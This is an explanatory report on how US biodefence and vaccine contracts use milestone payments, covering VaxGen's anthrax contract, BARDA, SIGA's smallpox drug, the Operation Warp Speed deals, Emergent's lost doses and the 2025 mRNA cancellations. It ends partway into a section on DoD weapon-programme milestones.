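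On 3 November 2006, the FDA put VaxGen's next trial on hold because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would be stable enough. HHS had required VaxGen to start the trial by 18 December. The company missed the deadline, and HHS cancelled the contract the next day, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

The contract therefore made the start of the trial a milestone but tied no payment to it, so HHS could not withhold a payment until VaxGen fixed the problem. It could only extend the deadline or end the whole purchase. HHS first extended the deadline and then ended the purchase.

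### What each side knew

GAO asked people on both sides how likely they had thought the vaccine was to succeed. Multiplying the contract price by their answers gives the revenue that each should have expected:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of success | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| An HHS official | 80–90% | $702–790 million |
| Industry experts, for a vaccine at this stage | 30% | $263 million |
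| VaxGen | 10–15% | $88–132 million |

VaxGen would have had to use this revenue to finish developing the vaccine and manufacture 75 million doses. The experts also based their 30% estimate on five to eight more years of work, far longer than the contract allowed.

GAO collected these figures after the contract had failed, so hindsight may have lowered VaxGen's estimate. HHS pointed out that the company's plans at the time of the award had projected success. But if VaxGen privately expected to fail, it had no reason to say so to a buyer offering $877.5 million.

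HHS could check what VaxGen told it with NIAID, which had been watching the company for two years. NIAID had twice extended VaxGen's first development contract, partly because of the stability tests, and its officials told GAO that they had considered a BioShield purchase premature. HHS later acknowledged that the results of a phase 2 trial in 2004 could not be interpreted. But the office that awarded the purchase had no objective scale for judging how mature a vaccine was. In May 2006, GAO's testimony to Congress, *Anthrax*, warned that the contract's milestones left little room for delay. Even so, after HHS cancelled the contract in December, its spokesman Marc Wolfson told BioWorld that the FDA's hold on the trial had been the department's "first signal" that VaxGen would miss its milestone.

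HHS defended the award, saying that four manufacturers had bid, that it had assessed them rigorously, and that the urgency after the 2001 attacks justified the risk. GAO answered that three years had passed by the time HHS signed, and that this was long enough to examine the vaccine properly.

The purchase also disrupted the work under NIAID's own contract with VaxGen, which was producing the best information. After the purchase award, NIAID cancelled several later milestones in its contract to free up money for earlier ones that VaxGen was struggling to meet. HHS denied that the purchase had displaced NIAID's support.

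### Why payment at the end suited VaxGen badly

VaxGen never had more than 120 employees. A large drug company might have assigned a whole department to the stability problem, but VaxGen could spare only a few scientists, and its chief scientific officer left during the phase 2 trials. The purchase contract made little provision for unexpected development work. VaxGen had to raise any large sum from investors, who would be repaid only if it delivered the vaccine, which the company itself thought unlikely.

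Project BioShield was meant to attract large drug companies. They stayed away, and small firms such as VaxGen took their place, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. The program therefore attracted the firms least able to wait for payment.

Earlier payments might not have saved the vaccine. NIAID told GAO that it had offered to pay for outside experts to help with the stability problem and that VaxGen had declined. VaxGen said NIAID had refused to fund the work that a panel of experts recommended. Whichever account is right, the company was losing key staff and had a technical fault it could not explain.

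Payment on delivery protected the taxpayer, because HHS could end the purchase without paying for any doses. But the government lost time. Five years after the attacks, it had no new vaccine and bought more of the old one, BioThrax, instead. By late 2007, HHS had ordered nearly 30 million doses of BioThrax.

### What the 2006 law allows

On the day HHS cancelled the contract, President George W. Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. The act created BARDA within HHS to fund advanced development, the work that turns a promising laboratory product into one that a factory can make and the FDA can approve. It also allowed milestone payments in BioShield purchases. The U.S. Code now sets these terms:

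- HHS may pay up to 10% of the contract amount in advance if it decides that the project needs the money to succeed. The firm must repay this if it fails to perform.
- HHS may pay a further 5% for each milestone the firm meets, up to half of the contract amount. The firm keeps these payments.
- HHS pays the rest only after the firm has delivered an acceptable portion of the order.
- HHS may pay a lower price for a product that the FDA has not yet approved and add a sum per unit if approval comes before the contract expires. The extra sum can cover units already delivered.

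Under these terms, HHS could have advanced VaxGen up to $87.8 million and paid it $43.9 million for each milestone, up to a total of about $439 million before delivery. One payment could have depended on a successful stability test, which would have given HHS a reason to look closely at the results long before the FDA stopped the trial. VaxGen would also have had money to work on the fault. If the vaccine had failed anyway, taxpayers would have lost whatever HHS had paid by then. The law limits that loss, and preserves much of the funder's leverage, by requiring HHS to withhold at least half of the money until the firm starts to deliver.

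A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority*, governs BARDA's development awards. BARDA may use contracts, grants, OTAs or prizes, and may pay by milestone. Anyone who accepts an award must give HHS continuing access to all data from the funded work and submit the data on request. BARDA therefore has information rights by law that the Pentagon has to negotiate for in an OTA. HHS must also connect firms with officials who can advise them on the FDA's requirements, which should make confusion like VaxGen's less likely.

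### How BARDA works with a firm

Sandeep Patel described BARDA's routine in an interview with Statecraft. The Department of Homeland Security keeps a list of the biological, chemical and other agents it considers material threats, and an interagency committee helps set priorities among them. BARDA's staff then look for firms with relevant technology. Patel's venture arm had people in Boston, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, and heard about new companies from investors and a network of startup accelerators.

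BARDA commits a small sum at first and adds more at each gate. It often requires the firm or its investors to share the cost, which Patel considers a useful way to share risk. Cost sharing also gives the firm less reason to present poor results as good ones, because the next stage will cost it money too.

Between gates, BARDA's experts work alongside the firm. Patel gave the example of a device that listens to a patient's cough for signs of infection. Clinical trial specialists constantly advised its developer on how to design and run the study. BARDA also has manufacturing experts for projects that need them. Such specialists could have helped VaxGen. They also let BARDA follow the work without relying on the firm's own progress reports.

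Late-stage trials are the most expensive part of development, and Patel said BARDA spends about as much on them per product as a drug company would. If a product does well, Project BioShield can pay for its final testing and buy it for the national stockpile. Some of the stockpile stays at the manufacturers' sites.

BARDA can negotiate a deal like this only if its contracting officers are comfortable working without standard clauses. Patel observed that the freedom of an OTA can make officials more cautious, because they can no longer defend their decisions by pointing to rules. His division set up a separate team that worked only on OTAs.

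Even a staged contract may let the government withhold very little money within a stage. In a 2016 agreement with Bioprotection Systems Corporation, HHS (2016) divided the work into a base period and options, with a fixed fee on top of estimated costs. The contracting officer could withhold at most 15% of the fee for an option period or $100,000, whichever was less. That amount would hardly change a firm's behaviour, so the government's leverage in such a contract comes from deciding whether to order the next stage.

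### SIGA's smallpox drug

BARDA's 2011 purchase of a smallpox drug shows how much money can depend on the FDA. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, but the United States and Russia keep samples of the virus, and HHS wanted a treatment in case someone used it as a weapon. SIGA Technologies, a New York company, was developing an antiviral capsule called TPOXX. BARDA agreed to buy 1.7 million courses, and SIGA agreed to add 300,000 at no extra cost, according to SIGA's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2018.

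SIGA delivered the 1.7 million courses between 2013 and 2017, but the FDA did not approve the drug until July 2018. Approval entitled the company to a "hold back" payment of $41 million, according to Citeline's *Siga Ready For Next Phase, New Cash With Smallpox Drug Approval*. BARDA paid another $50 million under an option linked to the FDA's approval of a seven-year shelf life. With these sums and SIGA's accounts, it is possible to work out roughly what BARDA had paid by the end of 2018:

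| Payment | Amount | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the purchase price | About $369 million | Manufacture and delivery |
| The amount held back | $41 million | FDA approval of the drug |
| The shelf-life option | $50 million | FDA approval of a seven-year shelf life |
| Development and support | $43.9 million | SIGA's reimbursable costs |

BARDA thus held back 10% of the original purchase price of about $410 million. This amount and the shelf-life payment, which both depended on the FDA, made up about a fifth of what BARDA eventually paid for the drug.

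The $41 million that depended on approval looks small beside the roughly $369 million BARDA had already paid for a drug the FDA might have rejected, but SIGA had other reasons to seek approval. If the FDA had approved a different version of the drug, the company would have had to replace the courses already in the stockpile. Approval also gave SIGA a priority review voucher, a right to faster FDA review of another product, which it sold for $80 million. In September 2018, two months after the approval, BARDA signed a second contract with SIGA. By early 2019 this contract was worth up to $600.1 million, including $536.2 million in options that BARDA had not yet exercised. The prospect of a second contract probably influenced SIGA more than the $41 million did.

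Because the FDA judged the product, neither SIGA nor BARDA could redefine success to suit itself. But nobody can ethically infect people with smallpox to test a treatment. For threats of this kind, GAO notes, the FDA relies on animal studies for evidence of effectiveness. Its approval is therefore weaker evidence that the product works than it would be for an ordinary medicine.

SIGA also had poor alternatives to selling to BARDA. The drug's label limits US sales to the stockpile, and SIGA described the international biodefence market as nascent. BARDA could therefore divide its second contract into small options and take its time exercising them. For the intravenous version of the drug, for example, it had separate options on three batches of bulk ingredient and three batches of finished product. It exercised the last of these options in March 2025, according to Edison Group's *SIGA Technologies*.

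SIGA's success with one product does not prove that BARDA's terms would have rescued VaxGen. A capsule is easier to make and store than a vaccine, and SIGA had seven years between signing the contract and winning approval. By March 2022, BARDA had supported 62 products that received what IFP calls a green light from the FDA, including four burn treatments, four treatments for radiation exposure, a second smallpox antiviral, an Ebola vaccine and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. IFP was arguing for a larger BARDA budget, and it does not say how many projects BARDA paid for and then dropped. The total shows that the agency can bring products to approval, but not how often it succeeds or how much the milestones helped.

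### Expiring stock, unstable budgets and single suppliers

Stockpiled medicine expires, so the government has to keep buying it. GAO calculated in 2007 that about $123 million worth of BioThrax would expire in 2008 and another $106 million worth in 2009. It proposed giving the older doses to the military, which vaccinates its troops, and replacing them with fresh ones. HHS put the possible saving at no more than $25 million a year and denied that every expired dose was a waste. HHS was right in principle about expired doses, because a stockpile is a form of insurance. But it gave no basis for its savings figure, and GAO noted that the military had bought about $55 million of BioThrax in a single year.

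The price can also rise. BARDA paid about $230 per course of TPOXX under the 2011 contract, counting the free courses and the shelf-life payment. Under the 2018 contract, the capsules were priced at about $310 per course. Inflation explains part of the increase, but BARDA also had no other maker of the same drug to compare prices with.

Another objection is that firms cannot rely on the money. Congress originally set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of BioShield purchases so that companies could trust the government to buy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2009), Congress then cut the fund twice, diverted some of the money to other activities, and was considering whether to divert more. This weakens the funder's leverage, because a firm will give up little today for an option that a future Congress may not pay for. HHS's cancellation of mRNA vaccine contracts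 in 2025 gave firms another reason to doubt the funding.

In BARDA's defence, Congress has provided large sums in emergencies, including $7.65 billion for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But IFP argues that emergency money arrives too late to build an industry. It attributes the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines partly to 15 years of earlier coronavirus research.

The objection that the government depends on single suppliers is harder to answer. SIGA owns no factories, and in 2018 it agreed to buy all of its drug's active ingredient from one manufacturer, Albemarle, until at least September 2021. BARDA would lose its source of the drug if it stopped paying SIGA, so threatening to stop gives it less leverage than SIGA's poor alternatives suggest. VaxGen's failure similarly left HHS dependent on the only maker of a licensed anthrax vaccine.

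HHS has tried to keep alternatives available in case a developer fails. NIAID was still funding Avecia's anthrax vaccine when VaxGen's failed, and BARDA's second smallpox antiviral is a fallback if SIGA cannot deliver. The U.S. Code lets HHS sign contracts with several firms and pay a premium to those that deliver first, but it also lets HHS promise one firm that it will be the government's only supplier of a product. Such a promise may be necessary when a single buyer orders every few years, because two firms sharing that order might each find the business too small to stay in.

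## COVID-19 vaccine contracts and the mRNA cancellations of 2025

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, the US government wanted hundreds of millions of doses of a new vaccine by the end of the year, whereas SIGA had had seven years to turn a signed contract into an approved drug. In May 2020 HHS and DoD launched Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme that backed six vaccines at once and paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. By March 2021 the two departments had obligated at least $20 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

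The companies' products were at different stages, and officials negotiated different terms with each company. Moderna received development money and then an order for doses, while Pfizer received only an order. Novavax received money for development and manufacturing before its vaccine had any authorization. Comparing the three helps show what a government gets for paying early.

### Three vaccine contracts

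Moderna and Pfizer, which worked with the German firm BioNTech, both based their vaccines on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow the instructions, and the immune system learns to recognise the protein. No company had brought an mRNA vaccine to market before.

HHS awarded Moderna $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and preparations for manufacturing. By December, HHS had raised its development support to $955 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). In August, DoD signed a production contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. It promised another $3 per dose if, by 31 January 2021, the FDA granted an emergency use authorization, which temporarily permits the use of an unlicensed product. DoD made performance-based payments as Moderna met production milestones, without waiting for FDA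 authorization. The contract also gave DoD four options, each to buy 100 million more doses at $16.50 per dose.

Pfizer's agreement, signed in July 2020, was an OTA for 100 million doses at a price of $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. The government owed nothing until the FDA had authorized or licensed the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered doses. If Pfizer abandoned the vaccine because it proved unsafe or ineffective, the government could end the agreement at no cost.

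Novavax also signed an OTA that month, for $1.6 billion and 100 million doses. It was paid for meeting milestones, none of which required FDA authorization. DoD could stop the work whenever it judged that doing so was in the government's interest, and would then negotiate a fair payment for what Novavax had done. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* lists Novavax among the firms that only sold doses, but GAO, which read the awards themselves, found that every company except Pfizer had received some money for development.

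| | Moderna | Pfizer | Novavax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development money | $955 million by December 2020 | None | Some |
| First large order | 100 million doses at $12.25, plus $3 for early authorization | 100 million doses at $19.50 | 100 million doses under a $1.6 billion award |
| Payment trigger | Production milestones, before authorization | Delivery, after authorization | Milestones, before authorization |
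| Cost to the government if the vaccine failed | Development money and milestones already paid | Nothing | Milestones already paid and a negotiated sum for unfinished work |
| Government officials in the factory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Licence for another manufacturer if the firm gave up | Yes | No | Yes |
| FDA authorization by late March 2021 | Yes, on 18 December 2020 | Yes, on 11 December 2020 | No |

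Pfizer and Moderna supplied most of the doses that Americans received. Novavax played no part in the early rollout. By late March 2021 it had announced final results from its British trial but none from its American one.

### What the development money bought

Officials told GAO that funding development let them see the work in a way they could not at Pfizer. The other five companies let government staff into their factories. Officers from the Army, BARDA and the National Institutes of Health told the team assigned to each vaccine about production problems as they arose, according to the Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023). Pfizer's representatives said their agreement gave officials no such right because the company had not accepted government funding.

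The government's rights to data were narrower than its access to factories. It generally obtained batch records, quality data and other technical information about production, but it did not obtain the vaccine formulas or the know-how needed to make the vaccines.

Development money gave the government less of an advantage in the design of clinical trials. Warp Speed staff helped companies plan their late-stage trials, and the Department of Veterans Affairs recruited volunteers through its hospitals. But the FDA also published the standard outcomes it expected COVID-19 vaccine trials to measure. Pfizer needed FDA authorization as much as Moderna did, so the agency could influence Pfizer's trial even though the purchasing contract did not.

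DoD's lawyers concluded that the government did not own the essential patents for any of the six vaccines. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology, but GAO could not establish what rights came with it. DoD therefore negotiated a new clause requiring any company that chose to stop making its vaccine, or went bankrupt, to license the formula and know-how to another manufacturer, which could sell only to the government.

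Five companies accepted the clause. DoD told GAO it could not get Pfizer to agree because the government had taken no part in developing Pfizer's vaccine. Officials doubted they would often use the clause even where it applied, because teaching another firm to make the vaccine might take longer than buying more doses of a competing vaccine.

With development money included, Moderna's vaccine cost the government almost the same per dose as Pfizer's first order. Moderna's first 100 million doses were priced at $15.25 each with the bonus, against $19.50 for Pfizer's, but the $955 million in development money added $9.55 per dose, bringing their cost to $24.80. The government then exercised two of its options at $16.50 per dose, which brought the average across all 300 million doses to about $19.27. In return for the development money, the government got access, a conditional licence and a fixed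 price for later orders. The money also gave the country a second mRNA vaccine, from a company that could not have paid for large trials and factories so quickly by itself.

Pfizer nevertheless won authorization a week before Moderna with no officials in its plants. This is weak evidence against oversight, because Pfizer made the whole vaccine in its own factories, whereas Moderna had never sold a vaccine and relied on three contract manufacturers. Pfizer could also finance its own trials and expect orders from governments all over the world, so its outside option in the earlier inequality was too good for the US government to demand much.

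### Lost doses at Emergent's factory

The programme's worst manufacturing failure happened at a plant where the government had reserved space under a multimillion-dollar contract. At this plant, Bayview in Baltimore, Emergent BioSolutions made the bulk ingredient for two Warp Speed vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's. In early 2021 an ingredient of the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated batches of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The FDA shut the plant that April, according to press reports collected in KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

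The losses turned out to be far larger than the company and officials had disclosed:

- Before May 2022 the company and US officials had disclosed the loss of 85 million doses, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*.
- In May 2022 congressional investigators raised the count to about 390 million. Emergent had discarded some 240 million of these in late 2020 and early 2021, before the public knew of any problem.
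- In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) added 135 million doses that the plant had made between August 2021 and February 2022. This brought the total to 525 million.

Emergent said the May figure was inaccurate. The dose counts were also estimates of what the bulk material would have yielded, not counts of filled vials. Even so, 390 million is close to the 400 million doses the government had ordered from the two vaccine companies together.

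The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) found that the Trump administration awarded the contract despite Emergent's history of serious deficiencies and warnings that the company was not ready. The committee's Democratic majority wrote this about a Republican administration, but other evidence also points to early trouble. AstraZeneca sent its own staff to help at the plant until December 2020, according to Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*. In that month alone, Emergent had to destroy about 30 million Johnson & Johnson doses because of contamination and equipment failure.

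The government did not act sooner partly because Emergent hid evidence. Just before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed signs of quality problems from batches of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, according to FDAnews' *Emergent Hid Quality Problems With COVID-19 Vaccines, New Report Shows*. About six weeks later, the company told the FDA that it had contaminated 15 million doses. An inspector who relies on warehouse labels can learn less than the firm's staff already know.

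The government also had no other manufacturer ready to replace Emergent. In March 2021 Emergent was the only company making AstraZeneca's bulk ingredient for the US market. Johnson & Johnson had signed up Merck as a second manufacturer, but Merck's facilities had not yet started work. Stopping work at Bayview in late 2020 would have halted domestic production of two of the six vaccines during the winter wave.

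The form of payment made matters worse. A fee for reserved capacity pays a company to keep a factory available, so the company does not lose the fee just because a batch is spoiled. Payment per usable dose would have made each contaminated batch expensive for Emergent. Johnson & Johnson's own contract allowed the government to terminate if the company broke manufacturing standards seriously enough and failed to fix the problem within 30 days. But terminating the contract to punish a supplier's mistake would have deprived the country of a vaccine that worked in one dose.

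### Economists on whether Warp Speed was worth it

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the pandemic did $26 billion of damage a day and that Warp Speed cost $13 billion, or half a day's damage. Other estimates of the cost are higher, but even GAO's count of $20 billion is less than one day's damage. One widely cited estimate is that the vaccines had saved about 140,000 American lives by May 2021.

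That estimate counts all the vaccines' benefits as the programme's. Pfizer had paid for its own development and might well have produced a vaccine without the US order, so a fairer test is how much time the programme saved. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza and Snyder, cites economists' calculation that having the programme's manufacturing capacity ready three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States. At that rate, Warp Speed would have paid for itself by bringing the capacity forward by only about five days.

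D'Souza and Snyder, whose paper is a preliminary draft, also explain why the government backed several technologies. Suppose it could fund only four vaccines in 2020. The four most promising each had an estimated 29% chance of success. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work would be:

1 − (1 − 0.29)⁴ = 75%

But three of the four used the same method, an inactivated virus, and would probably fail together if that method did not work against COVID-19. The true figure was therefore nearer 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance of success by itself. A gain of three percentage points is valuable because a vaccine can prevent trillions of dollars of harm.

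A second calculation compares ways of paying five hypothetical firms whose chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Each must spend $1 billion on development, and the government wants all five to try.

| Method | What the government offers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pull only | $10 billion to every firm that succeeds | $15 billion |
| Push only | $1 billion to every firm | $5 billion |
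| Mostly push | $850 million to every firm, plus $1.5 billion to every firm that succeeds | $6.5 billion |

The weakest firm will take part only for a prize of at least $10 billion, because it has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the government offers every firm that prize, it can expect 1.5 successes and a total payout of $15 billion. Push funding is much cheaper, but a firm with none of its own money at stake may pursue a pet project or inflate its costs. The mixed method requires each firm to risk $150 million, which may be enough to deter this.

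The example overstates how expensive pull funding was in practice, because it assumes that every firm is offered the same prize. A government that knew each firm's chances could offer the strongest $2 billion and the weakest $10 billion, which would lower its expected cost to $5 billion. Warp Speed did negotiate a separate price with each company. But a firm has a strong incentive to understate its chances when negotiating a prize, just as it has reason to overstate them when seeking a grant.

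Pull funding also keeps a firm focused on the last step, manufacturing. A vaccine company paid per dose must design a vaccine it can make in bulk, while a milestone payment for finishing a trial gives it less reason to do so. Emergent's reserved capacity shows what can happen when payment does not depend on usable output.

### When the method is worth repeating

D'Souza and Snyder conclude that a programme like Warp Speed suits emergencies that, like a pandemic, combine scale, speed and spillovers, meaning benefits to people other than the buyer. Alzheimer's disease does enormous harm but is not a sudden emergency, and they doubt that it justifies suspending the usual checks on waste and fraud. They would still use cheaper parts of the method for such problems, such as backing several approaches and moving some grant money into rewards for success.

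The Institute for Progress adds that the government must be able to specify exactly what it wants. Warp Speed had a simple, verifiable goal of at least one safe and effective vaccine by the end of 2020, and it could build on decades of mRNA research. The institute considers carbon capture a plausible candidate for the same approach, because an inspector can measure how much carbon a company has removed, and smartphones a poor one, because nobody can specify in advance what customers will like. D'Souza works at the institute, so the two assessments are not independent.

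A programme for COVID-19 tests shows that funding and staged reviews alone are not enough. The National Institutes of Health spent $1.5 billion of push funding on test developers, which first went through a week of intensive questioning and then a month of validation. Those that passed received support for clinical tests, regulatory approval and manufacturing. The programme led to 32 authorizations and more than 840 million tests, but Americans waited longer than people in some other countries for home tests that detect several infections at once. D'Souza and Snyder blame this delay on the culture of the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not on the technology.

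### Did the public keep too few rights?

Critics of the contracts argued that taxpayers took on much of the risk and got too little control in return. A $1 billion agreement with Johnson & Johnson lacked the usual protections against price-gouging, Becker's Hospital Review reported, citing NPR. The government had made the agreement through Advanced Technology International, a private firm that manages a group of defence suppliers, and members of Congress objected to the arrangement. Other transaction agreements (OTAs) were common in the pandemic, and three federal departments had obligated at least $12.5 billion through them by March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), which called for more transparency and oversight.

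The licensing clause supports the critics' case. It applied only if a company chose to stop production or failed financially. It gave the government no right to bring in another manufacturer if the country needed more doses, if the company raised its price, or if a factory made bad batches, which is close to what happened at Bayview.

DoD officials answered that competition among several vaccines would keep prices down, and that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give government orders priority, could help to expand supply. They were partly right, because Moderna's options fixed the price of up to 400 million further doses, and no company could have charged much more while rivals had vaccines to sell. But competition would not have protected the government if only Moderna's vaccine had succeeded. The options would have run out after 400 million doses, enough for 200 million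 people, and the company could then have charged whatever it chose.

Demanding stronger rights might also have had drawbacks. Pfizer turned down development money, and D'Souza and Snyder presume it did so to keep the government from making claims on its patents. If DoD had insisted on a broad licence as a condition of buying any doses, it might have lost its largest early supplier or received the doses later. It could have asked more of Moderna and Novavax, which needed the cash, though nobody can say how much more they would have accepted.

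### Moderna's pandemic flu award

The government later lost confidence in mRNA vaccines. In July 2024 BARDA awarded Moderna $176 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against influenza strains that might cause a pandemic, including the H5N1 bird flu then spreading among American dairy cattle. On 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, HHS added $590 million. The new money would have paid for a late-stage trial to test whether the vaccine worked, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration cancels $766 million contract with Moderna* (2025).

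HHS signalled in early March that it was reconsidering the award, and officials told Moderna they were reviewing all the previous administration's contracts, according to pharmaphorum's *Moderna's $760m-plus flu vaccine contracts are nixed by HHS*. On 28 May HHS gave notice that it would end the award. Moderna (2025) said the termination covered late-stage development and the government's right to buy the vaccine. Press reports put the loss at $766 million, the sum of the two awards, but Moderna had probably spent part of the first by then.

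Moderna had not failed a test when HHS cancelled its funding. On the day of the notice, the company announced interim results from a trial in 300 healthy adults. The share with antibody levels that experts associate with protection rose from 2.1% before vaccination to 97.9% three weeks after the second dose, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna’s candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*. Under a contract with a proof-of-concept gate, a firm would expect such results to take it to the next stage.

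HHS gave different grounds for the cancellation. Its spokesman Andrew Nixon said that a rigorous review had found further investment "not scientifically or ethically justifiable" and called mRNA technology under-tested, The Public's Radio reported. Antibody levels do not prove that a vaccine prevents disease, so it was reasonable to ask for more evidence, which the cancelled trial was meant to supply. The Associated Press noted that real-world data show mRNA vaccines are safe and have saved millions of lives. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had long been hostile to the technology.

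### The wider retreat from mRNA vaccines

On 5 August 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its work on mRNA vaccines, which HHS put at 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said the data showed that the vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu", and that the money would go to safer and broader vaccines. The decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025).

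Many reports described this as the cancellation of 22 contracts, but the department's list was more mixed:

- It terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech.
- It removed mRNA work from contracts with Luminary Labs, ModeX and Seqirus.
- It rejected or cancelled proposals that had not yet become contracts, including some from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur.
- It restructured joint projects with DoD that involved AstraZeneca, Moderna and others.
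- It told the manager of BARDA's venture fund to make no more equity investments in mRNA.

Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) listed Moderna's joint project with the University of Texas Medical Branch as cancelled, while HHS's revised announcement, issued two days later, listed it as restructured. Either way, part of the $500 million was for proposals that HHS had rejected, rather than money it had promised to firms and then withdrawn. The companies that made those proposals lost their bidding costs and the chance of a contract.

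HHS let some contracts in their final stages, such as those with Arcturus and Amplitude, finish to "preserve prior taxpayer investment". This is hard to reconcile with its stated reasons for cancelling the others. Money already spent is gone, so finishing the work made sense only if the results would be useful, which would mean the case against the technology was weaker than Kennedy suggested.

### How political termination changes the bargain

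Contracts that let the funder stop at a milestone rarely require it to give a good reason. The funder may stop because results were poor or because an election changed its priorities. A firm can reduce the risk of poor results by doing better work, but it can do very little about the risk of political change.

The vaccine firm from the earlier example had just passed proof of concept and expected to earn $90 million from the rest of its contract. Suppose it now believes that a new administration might decline to order the last stage or any doses after a successful trial. By then the firm would have spent $140 million on the trial and received $130 million. If the government cancelled, the firm would lose $10 million instead of gaining $90 million, so V falls by $10 million for every ten percentage points of cancellation risk. The table assumes that the firm can't return to its other customers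 after the trial, and gives all sums in millions of dollars.

| Chance of political cancellation | V | Costliest condition, one buyer (O = 5) | Costliest condition, many customers (O = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| 10% | 80 | 75 | 0 |
| 30% | 60 | 55 | None; the firm leaves |
| 50% | 40 | 35 | None; the firm leaves |

A one-in-ten risk of political termination is enough to remove all the Army's leverage over the firm with many customers. The firm with a single buyer will accept a much higher risk because it has so few alternatives. The risk of political termination therefore tends to drive away the companies with the best alternatives first.

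A contract can compensate a firm for this risk. Under AstraZeneca's 2020 agreement, if the government terminated because of certain events, such as a long FDA hold on the trials, the company could claim payment for the share of work it had completed and its reasonable termination costs. If the government decided that stopping was in its own interest, it also had to pay certain milestones in full, however much of the work remained. Such a clause makes it more expensive for a government to cancel because its policy changed than because of a setback like an FDA hold. But it also reduces what a funder saves by stopping, and a government that distrusts the technology may pay the penalty and cancel anyway. The clause doesn't protect a firm whose funder lets an option lapse, unless the parties add a fee for that too.

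The mRNA companies' later behaviour fits this account, although it also had other causes. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials. He blamed growing opposition to immunization among US officials, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). Official hostility can reduce a vaccine's sales as well as its funding, so the cancelled award was probably only one of his reasons. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist, warned that with the cancellations HHS was signalling that the government might no longer be a reliable driver of biomedical innovation, AJMC reported.

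Other funders have replaced only a little of the money. Moderna received $54 million, about 7% of the $766 million that HHS had awarded, from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases. Drew Weissman, whose research helped make mRNA vaccines possible, told Undark that private money had helped a few projects but its overall contribution was "very minor".

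The dispute also spread to the regulator. Early in 2026 the FDA, which is part of HHS, refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, then agreed to do so a week later. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that in June the agency's scientists pointed out shortcomings in the data. The agency had approved the vaccine by August, though *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) warned that scepticism about mRNA could still limit its use. A regulatory milestone protects a firm from a funder's change of mind only if the regulator decides independently. Moderna eventually won approval, but the refusal and reversal gave other firms reason to wonder whether they could count on the same outcome.

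### Vaccine funding in late 2026

BARDA still signs staged contracts for vaccines that don't use mRNA. In October 2026 it awarded IAVI, a nonprofit research organisation, $36 million of a possible $99 million for a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, the cause of a large Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (IAVI, 2026). The vaccine uses an engineered animal virus. The $36 million covers an early trial and manufacturing for clinical use, and BARDA has options to expand production later. CEPI pays for related work on the vaccine, so the project does not depend entirely on one government.

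The government may also be returning to mRNA for cancer vaccines. The National Cancer Institute plans to start a partnership in December 2026 to speed up personalised cancer vaccines, most of which use mRNA, according to Asianet Newsable's *BNTX, NVAX, MRNA Lead Vaccine Rally*, which summarises a New York Times report. Moderna and Merck already have such a vaccine in late-stage trials, and Moderna's share price had risen by more than 660% since the start of the year. With that much support from investors, Moderna needs BARDA less than it did in 2020, and will probably want better protection against cancellation before it agrees to develop another pandemic vaccine for the government.

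Smaller companies have less choice. Vaxart, which is developing a COVID-19 vaccine tablet, had received $278 million under its 2024 BARDA contract by the end of September (Vaxart, 2026). It expected to publish the main results of its trial of about 5,400 people by the middle of 2027, but expected its cash to last only into the second quarter of that year.

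## Milestone reviews in major weapon programmes

DoD reviews its largest weapon programmes at three points, called Milestones A, B and C. At each one, an official decides whether the whole programme may enter its next phase. Milestones in a vaccine contract release payments, but these do not, and the contractor may collect money for years between decisions. The sums are also far larger than in vaccine contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes on which DoD plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion.

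### What each milestone requires

The table shows the main requirements as they stood before DoD announced reforms in November 2025.

| Gate | What it allows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
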